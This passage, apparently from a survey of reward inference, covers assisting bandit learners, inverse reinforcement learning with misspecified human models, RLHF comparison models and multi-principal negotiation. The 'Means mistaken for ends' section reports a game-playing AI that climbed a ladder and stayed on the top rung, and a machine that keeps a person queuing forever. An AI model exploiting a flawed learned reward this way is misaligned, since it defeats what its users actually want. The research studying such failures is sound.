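The simulations used five kinds of learner and one expert. An epsilon-greedy learner suggests the arm with the best average nine times in ten and a random arm otherwise. Thompson sampling suggests each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the payoffs so far. The upper-credible-limit strategy favours arms that might turn out to be good, with some noise, and researchers have used it as a model of how people play. The Gittins index is the optimal strategy for an endless game with discounting. The table shows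 how much the robot's help changed the total reward, depending on the kind of person it was trained to help.

| Actual person | Trained for the right kind of person | Trained for an epsilon-greedy learner | Trained for an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
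| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |
| Expert who errs | +1.46 | +0.24 | +1.46 |

With the right robot, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, about half of what it had alone and close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy, the Gittins index. The gap remained because training found only an approximately optimal policy for the robot. This also explains why the right robot made the Gittins player slightly worse off, even though it could have matched the player's unassisted regret by pulling every arm they suggested.

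Treating a learner as an expert did harm in four cases out of five. It also distorted inference when the robot only watched. After seeing an epsilon-greedy learner make five choices, a robot that assumed it was watching an expert gave the true payoffs a lower probability density than it had at the start. A robot trained for an epsilon-greedy learner helped every learner except the Gittins player, so a rough model of learning can be enough. But the wrong model of learning can also do damage, as the robot trained for the Gittins player helped only one of the six players.

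When assisted, learners tended to have lower regret if their first five suggestions contained more information about the best arm (correlation −0.82). Less random strategies were generally easier to assist.

In another version, the robot chose each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. When helping a learner, it first pulled all the arms to give the person experience with them, then watched the person choose, and finally pulled the arm they seemed to prefer. It skipped the first phase when helping an expert.

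All these people were simulated, but some of the same researchers had already tested real people in a related game. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play 30 rounds with six arms. An algorithm gave advice, but the person always made the final choice. The algorithm's task was easier here because it could see the payoffs.

One of the algorithms was UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which adds a bonus to the average of any arm it has tried less often. Another was a version of UCB that explores less as the end of the game approaches. Playing alone, UCB had a regret of 23, the modified version 22, and people 23. But people's regret was 6 points lower with the modified version's advice than with ordinary UCB's. A third algorithm, which explored too little, had a regret of 36 alone, yet people did about as well with its advice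 as with ordinary UCB's.

People immediately switched to the suggested arm only about 4 per cent of the time, or roughly once a game. The advice mostly influenced their later choices. They also tended to do best with an algorithm that explored the way they did. So a machine that models people as either taking its advice or ignoring it misrepresents how they learn.

### What a learner reveals

When Russell posed IRL in 1998, he also asked whether an observer could determine the reward by watching an agent while it learns instead of afterwards. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) points out that watching the learning can make more of the reward identifiable. In a bandit, an expert who never errs reveals only which arm is best. A learner also tries the other arms and gives up on the worse ones sooner. An arm they drop after 20 pulls is probably much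 worse than one they drop after 200.

Guo and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a fixed multiple of 1/√n when estimating an arm's payoff, where n is the average number of times the learner pulls that arm. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many pulls. This makes the payoffs of bad arms hard to estimate, because good learners soon stop pulling them. For two standard families of bandit algorithms, Guo and colleagues built estimators that achieve the best possible rate from a single run.

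These estimators work only if the learner's algorithm is known and the learner's exploration depends on the payoffs. Someone who tries arms at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best one reveals nothing about how much the arms' payoffs differ, even though their average regret tends to zero.

Giles and Chan extended the idea from bandits to MDPs. In their simplest example, one action leads to an apple and another to a banana, but with probability ε the outcomes are swapped. If ε is 0.5, the choice makes no difference, so an expert chooses at random and reveals nothing. A learner who tries the first action and gets an apple tends to repeat the action if they like apples and switch if they don't. An observer who sees both the fruit and the learner's next choice can infer the preference whatever the value of ε.

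They also built an environment with four possible rewards that differ only by potential shaping. An observer watching a Boltzmann-rational expert can't tell them apart, but one watching a learner with a β of 5 eventually became almost certain which reward was the true one.

This works because the simulated learner starts out valuing every action at zero. If shaping raises the value of every action in a state, the first action the learner tries looks better than the untried ones, and if shaping lowers the values, that first action looks worse. The learner's early behaviour therefore differs between the four rewards, although its final behaviour is the same. But the observer can use this difference only if they know the learner's initial estimates.

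In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, learners were more informative than experts when both chose erratically (β = 2), but experts were more informative when both chose more consistently (β = 10). If the observer mistook a learner for an expert, or the reverse, the probability the observer gave the true reward was barely above its initial 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations.

The observer could be wrong about the details of the learning rule, though. Giles and Chan varied a parameter from 0 to 1 that sets how much the learner relies on the rewards that follow an action rather than on their own current estimates. When the true value was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent whenever it assumed a value from 0 to 0.8. The observer's errors were largest for the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common practice of letting people get used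 to a task before recording them.

Other methods make different assumptions about the learner. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the learner's policy improves over time. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the parameters of the learner's policy after every update. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the observer sees only states and actions but knows the learner's update rule and learning rate, which are easier to find out for software than for people.

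### Weaker assumptions about the learner

Looking back on the bandit paper in 2026, Lawrence Chan stood by its core idea that people often discover their preferences only through experience, and that a machine inferring those preferences has to allow for this. He considered the main result to be the failure of the robot that mistakes a learner for an expert. But he worried that the setting was too simple to be interesting, and he saw no clear way to build a model of human learning into usable algorithms. The paper had avoided this problem by training a neural network to find the robot's policy by trial and error. He thought a small application with data from real people would have been worth more than several of the theorems.

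*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes some of the setting's simplifying assumptions. The learner can act in an environment with many states, and the observer doesn't need to know the learning algorithm. The observer only watches and has to predict the reward at every step.

In one model, the only assumption about the learner is that they have no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss per step tends to zero. An observer can then find good actions by predicting a reward of 1 for the learner's last action and 0 for every other action. Under this prediction the best choice is to copy the learner's last action, so the observer repeats the learner's losses one step late. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most 1. With several states, the observer copies the learner's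 last action in each state, and the excess is at most the number of states.

But the observer can't recover the rest of the reward function from this assumption alone, since a learner who orders coffee every day also has no regret if all drinks are equally good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this kind of example to prove that, for any prediction method, there is a learner for whom the average error never shrinks. Guo and colleagues could estimate all the payoffs only because their learners were certain to explore in a known way.

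In the other model, the learner follows the Boltzmann formula with estimates that approach the true values. This person never stops ordering the drinks they like less, so their choices remain informative. The observer counts how often they take each action and sets

estimated gap between actions a and b = (1/β) log (frequency of a / frequency of b)

If someone with a β of 2 has ordered coffee 88 times and tea 12 times, the estimated gap in reward between the two is log(88/12)/2, or about 1. Their first few orders reflected poor estimates, but these matter less as the total grows. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error per step tends to zero. The guarantee gets weaker as the rarest action gets rarer. When there are several states, the method recovers the values Q(s,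 a) instead of the rewards.

The observer still has to know β, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited abilities may never reach the true values. Their results also apply only to learners who would do well without help, whereas the robot in the bandit game can help people who would otherwise never find the best arm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what an observer could gain by acting as well as watching.

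While a person is still learning, their behaviour reflects their current beliefs about their options, which may be wrong. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to recover these beliefs instead of the true payoffs. They show how to use the probability of each choice to infer how much better the learner thinks one option is than another. The method works only while the learner is still exploring. Once the learner chooses one option almost every time, very different beliefs about the others lead to nearly the same behaviour, so a small error in the estimated probabilities causes a large error in the inferred difference.

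The observer also needs to know the probabilities behind the choices, which it can't estimate from a single choice. In one set of simulations, the learner kept the same probabilities for at least 500 pulls at a time so that the observer could estimate them by counting, but people are unlikely to keep theirs fixed for that long.

### Helping people find out what they want

The robot in the bandit game can teach people about their preferences only by giving them experiences. A machine that uses language can also explain things. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) studies shopping assistants that do both. Someone buying their first hiking boots can say what they want to pay, but they may need to see boots before they know which style they like. If they have never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, they can't have a preference about it until someone explains why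 it matters.

In one study, 25 people each answered questions about ten features of a sweater, and could ask for examples or an explanation if they were unsure. Everyone asked at least once. They could then state a preference in 85 per cent of the cases where they had asked for examples and in 75 per cent of those where they had asked for an explanation. People needed help with different features, so an assistant can't use the same list of explanations for everyone.

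Saracay and colleagues then tested five leading language models with simulated shoppers who needed the same kinds of help. After a conversation of up to five turns, the model recommended five items and the shopper picked one, using only the preferences they had formed by then. No model led shoppers to the right item more than 56 per cent of the time in any of the three product categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the full list of preferences from the start, but shoppers chose the right item only 27.6 per cent of the time after a conversation with it. The models could search well enough, but they often left out or misdescribed important features and taught shoppers too little for them to recognise the right item.

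The simulated shoppers were easier to help than real ones, since one good example or explanation was always enough and they never changed their minds. Each also had a target item from the start, even if they couldn't yet describe it. The examples an assistant chose could help a shopper discover this target but not change it.

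## How wrong can the model of the person be?

A robot that mistakes a learner for an expert can leave the person worse off than having no robot. People depart from the usual behavioural models in many other ways. They are impatient and optimistic, and they mind losses more than they enjoy gains. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think it will never be realistic to write a model of human behaviour free of such errors, except perhaps in narrow domains. The practical question is therefore how much a given error in the model distorts the inferred reward.

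### Altering the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. If the reward may depend on the next state, the equation is

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

A rational person plans with this equation. Each change to it produces a simulated person with a different flaw:

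| Part | Change | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | A Boltzmann-weighted average | Makes random mistakes |
| Transition probabilities | Raise them to the power n and rescale | Thinks outcomes more predictable than they are (n above 1) or less (n below 1) |
| Transition probabilities | Multiply them by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale | Optimist (ω above 0) or pessimist (ω below 0) |
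| Reward | log(1 + gain) for gains, −c log(1 + loss) for losses | Minds losses more than they enjoy gains (c above 1) |
| Sum of present and future reward | Largely replace the sum with a maximum | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Lower γ, or plan only h steps ahead | Short-sighted |

When n is 2, the person in the café example believes the bus fails one morning in 17 instead of one in five. When c is 2, someone turns down an even bet to win or lose 1.

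Chan and colleagues simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the inference. Their first environment was a set of 20 random MDPs, each with 64 possible reward functions. The learner observed runs of up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. The log loss is 0 if the learner is certain of the true reward and 4.16 if it considers all 64 equally likely. The second environment was an icy grid with holes and two prizes, and the third was a road where a driver merged into a lane between two other cars.

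When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality and the person had a different flaw, the inference was often very poor, and could be worse than ignoring the person and keeping the prior. But when the learner had the right model, some flawed people revealed more about their reward than rational ones did. In the random MDPs, every flaw except loss aversion had this effect at some strengths. Extreme versions of a flaw usually made inference harder.

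A small example shows how both results can occur. On the way to work, a person passes a bakery and then a café, and stops at only one of them. Breakfast at the café is worth 4, and the learner wants to know whether a bun from the bakery is worth 0 or 1. A rational person walks on to the café either way, so the learner finds out nothing about the bun. A short-sighted person who thinks only about the next shop buys the bun if it is worth 1 and walks on if it is worth 0. If the learner knows that the person is short-sighted, it can work out the bun's value from one trip.

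Suppose the learner also considers it possible that the bun is worth 5, gives the three values equal probabilities, and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β at 1. The bun's true value is 1, but the short-sighted person buys it. In the learner's model, this would be a rare mistake unless the bun were better than the breakfast. The probability of 5 therefore rises from 33 to 92 per cent, and the probability of the true value falls to 6 per cent. A second purchase lowers the probability of the true value to 0.4 per cent, so more data makes the error worse.

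The driving test worked the same way. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly however much they cared about speed, so the learner gained almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which cut the learner's log loss from 1.39 to 0.69.

A model that captured the person's kind of flaw often beat the Boltzmann assumption, even if it got the flaw's strength wrong. But the learner needed a precise model to learn more from a flawed person than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to give short-sighted demonstrations on purpose, but they did not test this.

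### Overrating and underrating people

Researchers who use the Boltzmann model often set β to 1 without measuring it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it.

Suppose a person orders nine coffees and one tea. At first, the learner considers it equally likely that coffee is worth 1 more to them than tea or that they have no preference. With β at 2, which is about right for a coffee lover who behaves this way, the learner becomes 97 per cent sure that they prefer coffee. If its β is five times too low, it is still 80 per cent sure. If its β is five times too high, it is only 4 per cent sure, because at that β a person who preferred coffee would almost never order tea.

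Ghosal and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a person's choice is worse than the best one by d, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−βd), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. A low β then makes the learner less confident but doesn't make a wrong reward fit better than the true one.

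In simulations on grids, a learner that first estimated β by watching the person pursue four rewards it already knew did about as well as one given the true β. When the person was erratic, it did much better than one that assumed β = 1. Estimating β also helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared mainly about the best moment, but not with optimists. A learner with a model of the actual flaw often did far better.

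A study with seven real people gave similar results. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because the estimates led it to request comparisons. But to estimate β, the researchers had to tell people which reward to pursue and assume that they pursued it, which is harder to arrange outside an experiment.

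### Small errors in the model

A better model will usually still be slightly wrong, because no single number can correct every error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

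The first theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as we like, in every state and under every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its maximum.

For example, suppose a heating dial turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Under the learner's model, people who like warmth tend to choose high settings. One person likes the cold but is oddly drawn to settings very close to 0.98. They are more likely to choose any one of these settings than any setting elsewhere on the dial, but the range is so narrow that they rarely land in it. The model therefore describes their behaviour almost perfectly. If the learner's only observation is 0.98, however, it will infer that they like warmth. Hong and colleagues consider such cases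 unlikely in practice, because the data would have to fall exactly where the person departs from the model.

Their second theorem rules out such quirks. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which means that its graph bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. If this is true of both the person and the model, then

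average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

Halving the error in the model of the person halves the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward. This limit depends on a condition that can fail even for sensible behaviour. In one small grid, going up is the best move when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Hong and colleagues also derived upper limits on the divergence for particular flaws. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, the limit is proportional to the difference between the assumed and true factors and depends on how close each is to 1. Such limits can be very loose. In the café example, if the person's γ is 0.8 and the learner assumes 0.9, the limit is 20, but the actual divergence with β = 1 is below 0.002.

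In their experiments, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. One experiment used data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour, then moved the learner's model in stages from near-perfect play towards this program. The closer the model came to the program, the more accurately the learner inferred where the player was trying to land.

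This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. The theorem also assumes that the data would identify the reward if the model were right. And as Hong and colleagues point out, even a small error in the inferred reward can cause a large loss when a machine uses it in an unfavourable new environment.

### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate asked which errors in the model are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. They call an inferred reward good enough if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or, more weakly, has the same optimal policies. They proved that two rewards rank policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three kinds of change turns one into the other: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the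 action's average reward.

Suppose a model of the person would let us infer a good enough reward if it were correct. Skalse and Abate proved that using it for a person it doesn't describe is harmless if and only if that person always behaves as the model predicts someone with an equivalent reward would.

A wrong β passes this test because it only rescales the inferred rewards, which doesn't change how they rank policies. This is compatible with the harm Ghosal and colleagues found, because their learner had little data and a fixed list of candidate rewards. Modelling the short-sighted person at the bakery as far-sighted fails the test. They behave like a far-sighted person who prefers buns to café breakfasts, and that reward ranks policies differently from their own.

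The learner may not notice that its model of the person is wrong. Cao and colleagues' formula shows that, if the reward can be any function of the state and action, the soft version of the Boltzmann model can fit any behaviour in which every action sometimes occurs. A perfect fit in one environment is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

### People who change their plans

Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Many behavioural studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience.

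Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person with k equal to 1 who is thinking of joining a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, enjoying the results is worth 30 and going home is worth 0. At the start, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so the person buys the membership. But once they have bought it, exercising and enjoying the results is worth

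−16 + 30/2 = −1

so they go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals. A learner that assumes it would have to conclude that this person likes buying gym memberships, or at least doesn't mind the cost.

Even the right model of discounting may not be enough. Skalse and Abate proved that the behaviour of someone who doesn't discount exponentially generally contains too little information to identify the correct optimal policy. The gym can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the learner knows that the person always starts on whichever plan looks best at the moment, apart from Boltzmann-style mistakes, and considers two possible rewards:

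| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy results | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Second reward | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under either reward, buying a membership at first looks 1 point better than going home, and exercising later looks 1 point worse than going home. The person therefore behaves the same way and makes mistakes at the same rate. But judged from the start, the best plan under the first reward is to buy a membership and exercise, while under the second it is to buy a membership and go home. A machine designed to help couldn't infer from this behaviour whether to encourage the person to exercise.

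It is also unclear how to model someone whose plans are inconsistent. They might join a gym and force themselves to exercise, give up after paying, or foresee that they would give up and never join. Skalse and Abate therefore had to define several behavioural models, whereas exponential discounting needs only one.

### Options, information and long plans

A learner can have a correct model of how a person makes decisions and still be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose a coffee lover orders tea because the coffee machine is broken, but the learner assumes coffee was available. After a few such orders, the learner is almost certain that the person prefers tea. Freedman, Shah and Dragan's *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) is about this kind of error.

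Leaving out an option that the person did have can be less harmful. If someone chooses among coffee, tea and juice and the learner's list of options omits coffee, it learns nothing about coffee. But in the Boltzmann model, the ratio of tea choices to juice choices doesn't depend on the other options, so with enough data the learner can still compare tea and juice correctly.

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans discussed similar problems in a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL. One is that the learner may not know what information the person had. If someone walks to a café that closed down yesterday, a learner that assumes they knew this will look for a reward that explains why they would go to a closed café.

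Long-term plans also make rewards hard to infer. A student who studies every evening may dislike studying and care only about an exam months away. Inferring this would ideally require a long record of one person's behaviour, but most available data are short records of many people. Small errors in the model of the person can also affect its predictions more when plans are long.

### What a comparison expresses

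The same difficulty arises when people compare pieces of behaviour instead of demonstrating it. This affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train an AI system to score well on it. The usual assumption is that people comparing two short clips tend to prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards, but they may instead be judging how good the decisions were.

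*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) compares these possibilities in a delivery game. The reward is −1 for each move, 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Suppose two clips each show a car making three moves, starting six moves from the destination. In the first, it collects a coin and ends up seven moves away. In the second, it drives straight towards the destination. The rewards total −2 in the first clip and −3 in the second, so a person who adds up the rewards prefers the first.

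The alternative is to judge each clip by its regret, the value lost through bad decisions:

regret = Σ [ V(s) − Q(s, a) ], summed over the moves in the clip

With perfect play from the start, the car could earn 50 − 6 = 44. After the first clip, the most it can earn in total is −2 + 50 − 7 = 41, so the regret is 3. The second clip has no regret, so a person who judges decisions prefers it. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Knox and colleagues showed in 2022 that regret matched people's comparisons better than summed reward did, and that assuming people compare clips by regret led to better learned rewards.

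### Means mistaken for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage the wrong assumption can do. If someone chooses vegetables over ice cream, they may like vegetables better, or they may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. In the first case, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

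In Marklund and colleagues' model, people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state it ends in. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting point, and a learner assumes they consider only the rewards. Marklund and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data covering all the states, the learned reward is then the value function plus a constant. The learner therefore treats expected future reward as immediate reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

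They analyse an environment with three states, like a café that occasionally sells a rare coffee. An ordinary day is worth 0. On one ordinary day in 15, the person hears that the coffee will be on sale and can join the queue the next day. Queuing is worth −1, drinking the coffee the day after is worth 20, and then ordinary days return. A person who always queues and then drinks the coffee averages about 1.12 a day. But the person could stay in the queue indefinitely without buying anything, and would then average −1 a day.

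If an ordinary day has a value of 0, being in the queue has a value of 16.8 and having the coffee 18.9. Queuing is unpleasant, but it has nearly as much value as the coffee because the coffee comes next. A machine that treats value as reward therefore keeps the person in the queue forever, which is the worst possible policy. The same happens even when the learned reward is 85 per cent true reward and 15 per cent value.

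The problem arises because the person can't get the coffee often but can stay in the queue as long as they like. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case from a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An AI system trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only the three-state environment, and they leave open how common the problem is elsewhere.

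Mistaking regret for reward is less dangerous. In the queue, every unnecessary day has a regret of about 2.12, so a machine that minimised regret would leave the queue and get the coffee. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues noted in a 2024 paper that using minus the exact regret as the reward preserves the optimal policies. In that paper's tests, however, machines did poorly when the learned reward only approximated minus the regret.

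### Better models of people

One way to reduce these errors is to make the model more realistic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for people looking further ahead in some situations than in others. Its method learns one reward and several policies. Each policy adds up that reward over a different number of steps and uses a rougher estimate for everything later. A separate network sets the weight of each policy in each situation.

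They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each model's most likely action was the one the person took, in episodes held out of training.

| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth for everything | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
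| Mix of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying the depth clearly improved prediction, but direct imitation still predicted better than any of the methods that learn a reward. Better prediction also doesn't show that the inferred reward is closer to these people's true reward, which nobody knows. The new method's reward correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, only slightly below the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better model of how people plan rather than from a change in the inferred reward.

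The inferred planning depth did relate somewhat to personality. In the highway task, for example, people who described themselves as more impulsive changed their depth more when they were close to the car ahead. But repeated training runs agreed only weakly on this measure.

### Bringing people closer to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's feedback fit the learner's model better. They taught everyone the rewards in the delivery game so they could check the learner's inferences. They then tried to make people judge clips either by summed reward or by regret. One group saw the relevant number for each clip. Another learned how to calculate it, and a third had to apply that training to a different game. For a fourth group, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or about good decision-making.

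| Change | Target | People (changed / control) | Judgements closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Sum | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Sum | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Sum | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
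| New question | Sum | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the numbers isn't practical, because a learner that could calculate them would already know the reward. Training and rewording don't have this problem, but the groups were small. The significance tests also compared individual judgements, and each person gave about 50, so one or two unusual participants could have influenced the results.

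When people followed the assumed model more closely, the inferred reward wasn't always better. People trained to add up rewards did so, but the algorithm inferred a worse reward from them than from the untrained group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in what can be inferred from summed rewards.

Training people to use regret did not carry over to the new game, possibly because the calculations tired them. They may also have had less room to improve, since regret already fitted untrained people's judgements better than summed reward fitted the judgements of people trained to use it.

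In a version of the game with chance events, the researchers asked a different group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would consider both the rewards in the clip and the position where it ended, but the only significant change was towards regret. Different questions may therefore help us learn different things, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest combining them. In a lottery, for example, judgements based on summed reward would show that winning is better than losing, while judgements based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

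## What if the machine serves several people?

The methods so far estimate one reward function, even when the data come from many people, as with the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. But if a couple buys a household robot, it has to serve two people whose wishes will sometimes conflict. Researchers use the term "principal" for each person the machine acts for. They usually write about a principal's utility, which here means the total reward the principal gets.

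### A fixed weighted sum

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. Suppose the principals agree on how likely every outcome is under every policy. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, a Pareto optimal policy then maximises the average of a fixed weighted sum of their utilities:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with one principal's average utility on each axis. The robot can choose between policies at random, so the points fill a convex shape, one without dents. Every point on its upper right edge is the furthest point in some direction, and the weights give that direction.

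The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Even a robot that gives one principal a weight of 1 and the other 0 can be Pareto optimal. The weights also depend on the units, because doubling every number in U₁ has the same effect as doubling w₁. Behaviour alone doesn't separate how much people care from how reliably they choose, so a robot can't use IRL to set the units or learn which of two people cares more.

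### Principals with different beliefs

Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that fixed weights no longer work when the principals disagree about the facts. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

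If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to sharing, which is worth 20 to each. But a robot with fixed weights shares the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives all of it to the same person whatever the colour. However it breaks ties at 1/3 and 2/3, one person expects at most 20.

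Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, present a shorter version of the argument and add a simulation. In both papers, the robot knows the two principals' utilities and beliefs from the start, so it only has to work out how to combine them and does not infer anyone's utility from behaviour.

A Pareto optimal policy still maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], where E₁ is an average according to principal 1's beliefs and E₂ an average according to principal 2's. Suppose the robot will make an observation o before it acts. We can split each average by what the robot might see:

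Σ over o of ( w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o] )

The robot can decide separately what to do after each observation, so it should make each bracket as large as possible. After seeing o, it therefore acts as if the weights were w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o), which are each principal's original weight multiplied by the probability that principal gave to o.

For example, suppose the weights start equal and the robot watches a coin toss. One principal gave heads a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.3. If the coin lands heads, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Only their ratio matters, so we can rescale them to sum to 1, giving weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If it lands tails, the weights become 0.125 and 0.875. If both principals had given heads the same probability, the weights would have stayed equal, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

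This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, which lets Critch turn the problem into a single POMDP. In this POMDP, a hidden coin lands on principal 1 with probability w₁. If it does, the world works as principal 1 believes and only principal 1's utility counts. Otherwise, the same is true of principal 2. The robot never sees the coin, but its observations change the probability it assigns to each result, and these probabilities are the shifting weights. As in the one-person assistance game, standard POMDP algorithms can then find the policy.

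Desai and colleagues tested such a robot on a simulated frozen lake with two goals. Principal 1 wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeed, while principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five slips. When every move succeeded, the robot first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Under principal 2's belief, eight successes in a row had a probability of only 0.8⁸, or 0.17, so principal 1's weight had grown about sixfold relative to principal 2's.

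When the robot's moves could slip, the first one did. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover. Desai and colleagues also calculated how much reward the losing principal still expected at each step, because someone who expects nothing more might stop cooperating. Principal 2 still expected some reward until the robot turned, while principal 1 expected none after the first move.

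### Accuracy and fairness

The rule gives more weight to people who predict well, whether or not they have the greater need or the better claim. Suppose two principals agree to start with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 because the first needs the robot's help much more. If the first gives heads a probability of 0.3 and the second gives it 0.9, then after three heads in a row the first person's weight falls to 0.25 and the second's rises to 0.75.

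Critch replies that both principals would want this rule in advance, because under any other rule they would miss a bet that both expect to benefit from. But both expect to benefit only because they disagree about the facts, and they can't both be right. In the cake example, the bet always produces a total utility of 30, while sharing produces 40.

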